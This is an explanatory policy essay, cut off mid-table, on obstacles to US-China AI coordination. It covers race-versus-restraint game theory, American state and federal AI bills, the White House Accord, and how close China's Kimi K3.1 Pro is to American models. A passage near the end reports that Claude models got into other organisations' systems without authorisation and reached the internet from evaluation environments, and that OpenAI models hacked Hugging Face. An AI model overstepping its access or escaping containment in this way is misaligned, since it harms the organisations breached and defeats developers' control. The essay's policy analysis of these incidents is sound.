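# Obstacles to AI coordination between the United States and China, and the role of European AI rules

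## Three sets of AI rules and the problem of acting alone

AI coordination between states means any joint effort to manage the risks of artificial intelligence, such as common rules, warnings of accidents or agreed limits on what developers may build. Most of the discussion concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Companies sell these models across borders, and a model that fails seriously or is used in an attack could do harm far from the developer's home country. Yet each government must decide how strict to make its own rules without knowing what other governments will do.

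Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. The American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The European Union has far fewer, of which Mistral in Paris is the best known. A limit on European developers alone would affect few frontier models. A limit on American developers alone would leave Chinese developers free to continue, and vice versa. A limit agreed by both countries would cover nearly all frontier developers, which is why these two governments matter more than any others.

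### American pledges and state laws

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. President Donald Trump's administration prefers voluntary arrangements with the companies. *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*, by the law firm Alston & Bird, notes that the administration's June 2026 order on AI security disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for models. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge of internal controls and outside audits that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The binding duties come from California, New York and Illinois, whose laws require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents (KPMG, *State AI safety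 laws*).

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, because the old name was too modest for what current systems can do (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, pointed out that the order changes the term but uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. Nearly everyone outside the administration uses "superintelligence", as one word, to mean AI far beyond human ability, so an American pledge on "super intelligence" and a proposed ban on "superintelligence" can concern quite different things. Federal agencies are also inconsistent. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal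 agencies*, found both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence" on State Department and Energy Department pages in early December.

### China's binding rules

China has no single comprehensive AI law, but DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* lists specific laws, regulations and mandatory national standards that cover different kinds of AI service. China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect more than two years before the EU's AI law entered into force.

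| In force from | Rule | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Security assessment provisions | Online services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| March 2022 | Algorithm recommendation provisions | Registration of algorithms; a way for users to opt out |
| January 2023 | Deep synthesis provisions | Labels on synthetic media; real-name registration |
| August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI | Text, image, audio and video services for the public |
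| September 2025 | Labelling measures and a mandatory standard | Marks on AI-generated content |
| January 2026 | Cybersecurity Law amendments | AI provisions; fines of up to 10 million yuan |
| July 2026 | Interim measures on "humanised" services | AI that simulates a personality and engages users' emotions |

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if the service is "capable of creating public opinions or social mobilization". Regulators wrote that test in 2018 for forums, blogs and chat rooms, but a general-purpose chatbot with a large audience plausibly meets it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's list of Chinese AI rules, all the AI-specific regulations require the same assessment. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work,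 describes the result for generative services as approval before deployment. After launch, the company has to label what the service generates, and a chatbot with a simulated personality is also subject to the July 2026 measures. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that the authorities have lately turned from writing rules to active supervision.

The rules' main aim is to control political speech, as the public-opinion test indicates. The Longterm Wiki's summary also lists "socialist values" among the requirements for generative AI and "positive energy" among those for recommendation algorithms, which are official phrases for content that suits the Communist Party. But the generative AI rules go beyond censorship. They also require providers to avoid endangering people's physical or mental health, respect privacy and reputation, and make their services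 more transparent. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* finds that these duties basically align with several of the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies. The government also strongly promotes AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to embed the technology in science, industry, consumption, public welfare and government.

This system is weaker on frontier risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. China's cybersecurity standards committee released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. The framework sorts AI risks into categories and recommends measures against them, but Morrison Foerster classes it as a non-mandatory standard. Of the technical standards that the International Bar Association's *China's regulation of artificial intelligence* describes, the one on labelling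 is mandatory, while the one on the security of training data carries the code "GB/T", which marks a Chinese standard as a recommendation.

So China does regulate its AI companies, but its rules don't limit frontier development. None of the binding rules in the table caps how capable a model may be, and the generative AI measures apply only to services for the public, not to models a laboratory keeps for its own use. China's administrative system can hold back a product until officials approve it. Officials built that system mainly to control content, though they could presumably use it for other purposes.

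### The EU's single statute

The European Union has a single binding AI law for all 27 member states, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the EU AI Act. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. A 2026 amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk, from prohibited practices down to uses with light transparency duties. It also sets separate obligations for general-purpose models, with the strictest applying to the most powerful. Any company that puts a model on the EU market must comply, wherever it is based, so at the frontier the Act applies mostly to American and Chinese products. The Union adopted it unilaterally, without a matching commitment from the United States or China.

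### Why a government may refuse to go first

Elementary game theory shows how a government can want restraint and still decline to begin it. Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraining their frontier developers and letting them race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below represent how good each outcome is for each country, with the American figure first.

| | China restrains | China races |
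|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China shows restraint, the United States gets a payoff of 4 from racing and 3 from restraint. If China races, the United States gets 1 from racing and 0 from restraint. Racing is therefore one point better for the United States whatever China does. China's payoffs are the same, so both countries race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

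The two governments could end up in a race even if neither is reckless. In the table, both prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but the country that restrains itself first risks a payoff of 0. A promise from its rival gives it little assurance, because a rival that expects restraint does best by racing. This is the logic behind the race argument, the claim that a country that restrains its own developers will lose a decisive lead to a rival that does not.

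If racing alone carried a substantial enough chance of an accident that would harm both countries, its value would fall from 4 to 2, with the other values unchanged.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States now does better to restrain if China restrains (3 against 2), but still does better to race if China races (1 against 0). Joint restraint has therefore become stable, as a joint race is, meaning that neither country gains by changing course on its own. Which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. If the United States puts the probability of Chinese restraint at $p$, its expected payoff is $3p$ from restraint and $2p + (1 - p) = 1 + p$ from racing, so restraint is better when $p$ is above one half. In the first table, the expected payoffs are $3p$ and $1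 + 3p$, so racing is better whatever the value of $p$.

(An accident would lower the other racing payoffs as well. That makes no difference if a Chinese race takes the same amount off the American 0 and the American 1, because the United States compares those two figures only with each other. If two racers made a disaster much likelier than one, the 1 could drop below the 0. In the second table restraint would then be the better choice even against a rival that races, and a case for stopping alone has to rest on something like that.)

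*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) recounts that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms competition in both forms in 1978. The second form is called a Stag Hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, while each is tempted to run off after a hare. Cooperation is easier in a Stag Hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can still fail. Suppose that both governments accept the risk of an accident but regard falling behind as a disaster, worth −3 instead of 0. Each would then need to be more than 80 percent sure that the other would hold back before restraint became the better choice. Cooperation also fails if even one government believes the payoffs in the first table. If American officials think that racing alone is worth 4, they will race, and Chinese officials who would gladly have matched restraint will race in reply.

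Repetition can make cooperation possible even in the first table. Suppose that the two countries face the choice every year, and that each restrains until the other cheats and then races forever. Let $\delta$ be the weight a government gives to next year relative to this one. Steady restraint is worth $3/(1-\delta)$. Cheating brings 4 once and 1 in every later year, or $4 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Restraint is at least as good whenever $\delta$ is one third or more, which is not demanding. If a violation stays hidden for $n$ years, the condition tightens to $\delta^n \ge 1/3$, so with four years of concealment $\delta$ has to be at least 0.76. Verification, the means by which each side checks that the other keeps an agreement, is therefore important. The calculation also assumes that the contest continues from year to year. If one successful sprint settled it for good, later punishment would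 deter nobody, which is why the word "decisive" matters so much in the race argument.

Both tables treat each country as a single player. Companies within each country face much the same choice against one another, but their government can impose one rule on all of them, and nobody can do that to the two governments. "Restraint" also comes in degrees, and the rules already in force suggest that governments will act alone when they expect to lose little by it. Halting the training of larger models might give a rival the lead, while labeling synthetic video or publishing a safety protocol would not obviously do so.

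Much of the policy dispute is about which table is right. American official language leans towards the first. Trump's order of November 2025 on AI for science, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, describes the country as being "in a race for global technology dominance". Support for the second comes partly from AI companies themselves. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked draft prospectus for investors warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In remarks quoted by Giella, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it is hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. These warnings are notable because the firms have money at stake, but neither includes a figure for the danger, which is needed to choose between 4 and 2.

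Theory cannot supply the numbers in the tables. They depend on how long a technological lead lasts, what a country can do with it in that time, and how likely racing is to cause a disaster that crosses borders. Dasdan argues that AI development has the structure of the first table, but only if the payoffs meet stated conditions. Computer-checked proofs confirm what follows from those conditions, but not whether the two governments face them. Dasdan also ranks the governance of transformative AI as a harder coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons, using an index that the paper describes as heuristic.

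## The fight over American AI laws and the argument about losing to China

American politicians and AI companies have used the race argument against one proposed law after another since 2024. Set out as premises, it goes like this:

1. A lead in frontier AI is decisive, because the country that holds it gains military and economic power that its rival cannot easily win back.
2. Rules slow developers down.
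3. The rival will not slow down in return.
4. So a country that adopts rules alone does itself more harm than good.

The first three lines are not enough to establish the fourth. A rule that delays developers by a week and prevents a disaster could be worth having even if the lead is decisive and China never pauses. The argument works only if the delay is large compared with the lead and the rule's benefits are small compared with what is lost through the delay. Its proponents rarely quantify either comparison. American experience can partly show how rules affect developers, but the size of the lead and China's intentions are separate questions.

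"Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which the White House published in July 2025, argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, has emphasized the argument that rules slow developers. At a hearing in May 2025, he attributed America's lead over Europe to the light regulation of the early internet and said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the same hearing that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous". In August 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global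 AI superiority".

These arguments are stronger together than separately because they don't require any single rule to be ruinous. A developer with customers in every state could face fifty definitions of a frontier model and fifty attorneys general, and an approval requirement in one large state would give its officials power over releases everywhere. If AI increasingly helps to build the next AI, each lost month also comes to mean a larger gap in capability. Congress can add rules later, but the United States may never regain a lost lead.

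### California's two bills

The first big test was SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Their developers would have needed a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

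OpenAI opposed the bill with a mild version of the race argument. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that AI needed federal rules because of its implications for American competitiveness and national security. Anthropic judged that, after amendments, the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, and his stated reasons did not include China. His main objection was that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public a "false sense of security", since a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. Earlier that month he had also said he was worried about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers. Like the race argument, this was a concern about slowing developers down, but he was worried about the loss to California.

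A year later to the day, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, despite another appeal to international competition from OpenAI. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, had compared the contest with the space race and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had agreed to federal testing or signed the EU's code of practice for AI models. Newsom said the law would protect communities while letting the industry thrive.

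Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 after vetoing the earlier bill had more to do with changes in the bill than with any change in the rivalry with China, which had if anything become more prominent since the Chinese company DeepSeek's success that January. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the liability for catastrophes, leaving mostly disclosure rules. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Wiener had also followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom set up after the veto, and Anthropic endorsed the bill.

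### The moratorium and the executive order

Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI altogether. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz took it up in the Senate, tied it to federal broadband money and presented it as a way to win the AI race. After the moratorium failed, he named China among its enemies, along with Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader.

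The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it, and even Cruz voted with the majority. The count exaggerates the opposition, because the moratorium's supporters gave up after a compromise collapsed the night before. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had negotiated the compromise with Cruz, withdrew her support, saying the deal would let big technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Seventeen Republican governors had also objected on behalf of their states. These opponents could accept that China was a rival and still oppose the moratorium, because they thought that protecting children, musicians and state authority mattered more, or that a ban on state laws had little to do with China.

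Three weeks later the Action Plan pursued the same aim through funding. It recommended that federal agencies keep AI money away from states with "burdensome" rules, but said Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. The plan also supported some safety work. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in an archive of AI policy documents, lists interpretability research, model evaluations and national security assessments among the plan's priorities.

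In November 2025, Trump wrote on social media that without one federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race." Republicans then failed to add preemption, which would have let federal law override state laws, to the annual defence bill. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, in which he described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous laws and threatened some broadband funding. It also cited reasons unrelated to any race, such as the concern that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might push models towards false answers. Trump left child safety laws out of the preemption he asked Congress to pass, which suggests that the White House understood why the moratorium had failed.

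An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. To override a state law, the federal government needs an act of Congress, a regulation authorised by such an act, or a court ruling that the state law breaches the Constitution or existing federal law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this point against every federal move to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In late October 2026, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described Colorado as the test case in the courts.

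### Federal bills in 2026

The most serious attempt at a bargain came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would impose federal duties on frontier developers and, in exchange, override state laws on AI development for three years. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that it would also write existing federal AI programmes into law. Labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed the 269-page bill, the Democrats within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

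By September other bills had joined it, but none had enough support to pass.

| Sponsors | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Public risk frameworks and twice-yearly audits for large frontier developers; three-year preemption of state laws on AI development |
| Warner (D) and Schatz (D) | An AI Safety Board with enforceable standards; access to new models at least 45 days before release; incident reports within 30 days, or 72 hours for imminent threats to national security |
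| Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | An Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
| Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | A "kill switch" in powerful frontier models; federal power to order shutdowns |

Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson argued against a moratorium on AI development by warning that "we will lose our edge to China", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He added that companies could slow down if they wanted to and did not need the government to tell them. Trump relied less on the China argument. He called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

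On 29 September Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, wanted a role for "independent judges" and warned against legislating in haste. He also insisted that any federal standard deal with the "patchwork of state laws", and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. Most of these objections do not depend on competition with China. Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety and was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

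The two parties are less neatly divided over preemption than their speeches suggest. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, so she might accept it in exchange for a strong one. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for mandatory testing before release on grounds of national security, the same concern that leads Cruz to resist such a requirement.

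### The White House Accord

Technology executives were having lunch with Trump while Cruz was blocking Warner's bill. That afternoon, Trump and the heads of six companies released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but Amazon did not sign.

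The companies accepted four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out in detail:

- Internal controls track what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training as well as after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems without authorisation.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
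- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

On paper, the accord goes further than California's SB 53, which does not require audits. But unlike SB 53, it creates no legal requirement, and its text goes no further than stating that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

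The accord originally had no dates. Trump put AI policy under a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December its chairs and the companies agreed on deadlines for "four central goals of its nonbinding accord" (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also reported a January date for the board reviews. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will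 use. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards, so they will have a large say in what counts as passing.

Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The EU, by contrast, can fine the same companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaking its rules, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026).

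The pledge could gain some force through California's SB 53, which allows civil penalties against a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. If a company wrote the accord's audits into that framework, California could enforce them. The White House wants to override state laws of this kind, but they may be the best available way to enforce its own agreement.

### A proposed ban and a new Congress

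At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same month. The bill uses "superintelligence" in its usual sense, not the administration's. It would outlaw such systems and others with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill's definitions would criminalize some of today's AI. Casar has since described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

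Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January. AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, so the result was hardly a referendum on racing China. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Gold (2026) reports in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders started preparing for a Democratic Congress weeks before the election, even while the White House was welcoming them.

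Many of the election winners campaigned on AI safety rules, and Echikson and Bologa (2026) suggested in *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* that the elections may end the policy of letting companies police themselves. But Trump can still veto bills, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the veto makes a light-touch law the realistic outcome. A general pause has almost no chance of becoming law under this president. Disclosure and testing duties have a better chance, at least if Republicans get some preemption of state laws in return, so the cost of these duties is a practical question.

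### What safety rules cost a developer

There is little direct evidence that safety rules slow frontier developers. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and nobody can observe the same companies without it. OpenAI and Anthropic, both headquartered in San Francisco, have not visibly stalled. On the day of the accord, nine months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI announced what Basu described as a sweeping slate of products, while Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Both might have moved faster without the law, but a slowdown large enough to lose the race to China would presumably be easier to notice.

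Privacy law offers better support for the premise. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by the economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's data protection regulation took effect, and that half as many new ones arrived. That is a large effect, but the market was full of small developers, for whom a fixed compliance cost can exceed the value of the product. SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue. The finding therefore counts more against laws like Colorado's, which cover ordinary businesses that use AI to make decisions about people, than against a rule for half a dozen of the richest laboratories.

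Stock prices are harder to interpret. Smith noted a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares in the days after the midterms, so investors apparently expected the new Congress to cost the industry money. But voters in ten states had also just approved limits on new data centres, which may explain part of the sell-off. Frontier developers need enormous amounts of computing power, and a shortage of places to put it would probably slow them more than any reporting duty.

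How much a rule slows a developer also varies greatly with the kind of rule. A disclosure requirement takes staff time. If writing frameworks and incident reports took 1 percent of a developer's research effort, and progress fell in proportion, the developer would lose about four days a year. The 1 percent figure is surely too high, because the leading companies were mostly writing these documents before any law required them.

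Requiring outside testing can delay a model's release. Warner's bill would give the board access to a model at least 45 days before release. A company that already allows some time for outside testing would have to add only enough days to reach 45, and one that already allows 45 or more would face no added delay. The federal government has a voluntary programme that lets companies submit models up to 30 days before release, according to Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*. A company that uses the full 30 days would have to wait another 15 days under the bill.

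This delay doesn't accumulate, because engineers can train the next model while officials test the current one. The tenth release would be 15 days late, the same as the first. If America's lead in released models is about three months, a 15-day delay is noticeable and a 45-day delay would use up half of it. However, the company can keep using the model internally, which matters most if AI is speeding up AI research. Chinese developers who learn from the outputs of American models would also have to wait for the release. The company does lose some weeks of sales from each new model, which leaves it less money for the next one.

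The race argument is most convincing against a pause on training by one country alone. If the United States paused for six months and China carried on, a three-month American lead would become a three-month deficit. Anyone who supports such a pause has to answer this argument directly.

American debate tends to treat these cases as the same. Johnson's warning about losing the edge to China concerned a moratorium on development. Two weeks later, Cruz invoked the race against a bill that mainly required standards, 45 days of access and incident reports. The White House itself seems not to believe that every safety measure loses the race, since it set the companies a deadline for hiring auditors. Its defenders can reply that companies can revise a voluntary control in a week, whereas a statute may remain in force long after the technology has changed, and that fifty statutes are worse. This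 is a fair argument for a single, flexible federal law, but a weak one for having none. State laws for frontier developers also differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests, since New York's governor signed that state's law in December 2025 on terms that brought it close to California's.

Altman has also undercut the premise. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that this is hard to reconcile with the industry's claim to be in a race it cannot escape. A company can choose a convenient time for its own slowdown, which a legal deadline does not allow, but a developer that can slow down voluntarily can probably also wait 15 days.

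### Whether an accident could cost the lead

Supporters of rules who accept that the race is real argue that a serious accident could lead to emergency shutdowns, lawsuits and a public revolt against the technology, and that the country where it happened would fall behind. Huang made a similar point at the White House when he said that "safety is how trust is earned".

The reply can be put as a simple inequality. Let $d$ be the delay a rule causes, $A$ the setback from a serious accident and $\Delta p$ the amount by which the rule lowers the probability of one. The rule protects the lead, on average, when

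$$\Delta p \cdot A > d.$$

If an accident would halt American development for a year, a testing duty that delays development by half a month must lower the risk of an accident by a little over 4 percentage points to make up for the lost time. A four-day delay from a disclosure duty would require a reduction of only about 1 point, while a six-month pause would require 50. This reasoning therefore supports light rules far more than a pause. The case for a pause has to rest on the harm the accident itself would do to people in any country, rather than on the race.

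Both quantities on the left are uncertain. There is some reason to think $A$ could be large. Senator Brian Schatz, the co-sponsor of Warner's bill, said that a "catastrophic event" before the election should bring the Senate straight back to Washington, and laws written in the aftermath are unlikely to be light. Self-driving cars are a small precedent. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. But Waymo, Cruise's American competitor, kept driving, so the accident did very little to set back the United States in self-driving cars.

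As for $\Delta p$, the record of 2026 gives disclosure laws only modest support. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. SB 53 was in force during all of these incidents. A published framework can expose a careless developer, but it doesn't contain a model. Anthropic's models reached the internet from environments meant for evaluating them, so a duty that begins 45 days before release could easily start too late. Rules on how companies isolate models during training and testing would address the problem more directly. The accord's first layer covers training and testing, and Warner's bill would make security controls enforceable. Such controls also make it harder to steal an unreleased model, which should matter to someone worried mainly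 about China.

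## How close China is: the case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Beijing company Moonshot AI opened its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers on 23 October 2026 and published the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, on 4 November. This makes it an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter without asking the developer. The race argument assumes that China could take America's lead and that Chinese developers will not hold back. Moonshot's release helps to test both assumptions, because the model came close to the best American ones and Moonshot deliberately made it worse at hacking.

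K3.1 Pro is Moonshot AI's earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which developers improve a finished base model by having it practise tasks. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). Those are the developer's own figures, but an independent tester, Artificial Analysis, got a similar result. On launch day it gave the model 55 points on its general index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

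### Three months, six months or two years

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in days. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index built for comparisons over time, then finds the day when a publicly available closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, first scored as high. K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

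By 3 December the same comparison gave 93 days, or about three months, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best closed score had meanwhile risen to 368. Counting back from 23 October, when customers could first use K3.1 Pro, gives only 52 days. A gap of this kind grows by a day every day until the next release, so a single figure depends heavily on the date of measurement. The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging, and found a lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index.

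These figures compare open models with closed ones, but they also serve as estimates of the gap between China and the United States because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight model is Chinese. America's best open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's count.

The gap is longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That estimate came before K3.1 Pro and used GLM-5.3, a model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested Moonshot's K3.1 Pro on three simulated computer networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 8 December 2026) found that it did about as well as Anthropic's model, which dates from June, about five months before Moonshot made K3.1 Pro's weights public.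 Neither model got through the hardest network. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

One reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model to tests with public questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, fits this pattern. The Decoder reported that it came close to leading American models on popular benchmarks but was far behind in cybersecurity and mathematics. The three-month figure therefore probably understates China's lag somewhat. However, Moonshot itself caused part of K3.1 Pro's lag in hacking.

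China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap between the two countries as a whole is smaller. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one.

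The same newsletter put the doubling time for new capacity at nine months. A sevenfold difference takes nearly three doublings, so if American capacity has grown at the worldwide rate, China has roughly what the United States had a little over two years ago. Chinese developers are thus years behind in chips but months behind in models. They can narrow the difference by renting chips abroad, learning from the outputs of American models and using methods that others have already shown to work. Moonshot also needs less computing power to build one good model than a country needs to run millions of copies of it. If the advantage from AI comes from running it at scale, in research or industry, the American lead is much larger than three months.

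Unreleased models complicate every estimate based on public ones. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If $g$ is the public gap, and American and Chinese developers hold their models back for $u$ and $c$ months before release, the real gap is

$$g + u - c.$$

If an American developer waits three months to release a model ($u$) and its Chinese rival waits one month ($c$), a public gap of three months means a real gap of five. Outsiders know neither $u$ nor $c$.

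The United States leads China, but its lead in public models is short enough to lose. By Raschka's figures, the lag of Chinese models on the day their weights came out has fallen from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. A lead of two to four months in public models has not so far given the United States an advantage that China could not win back. People who call the lead decisive must be referring to a future development, such as AI that improves itself so quickly that China could never make up a three-month lag.

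### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights. It measured the effect with an in-house test in which a model tries to exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
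| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

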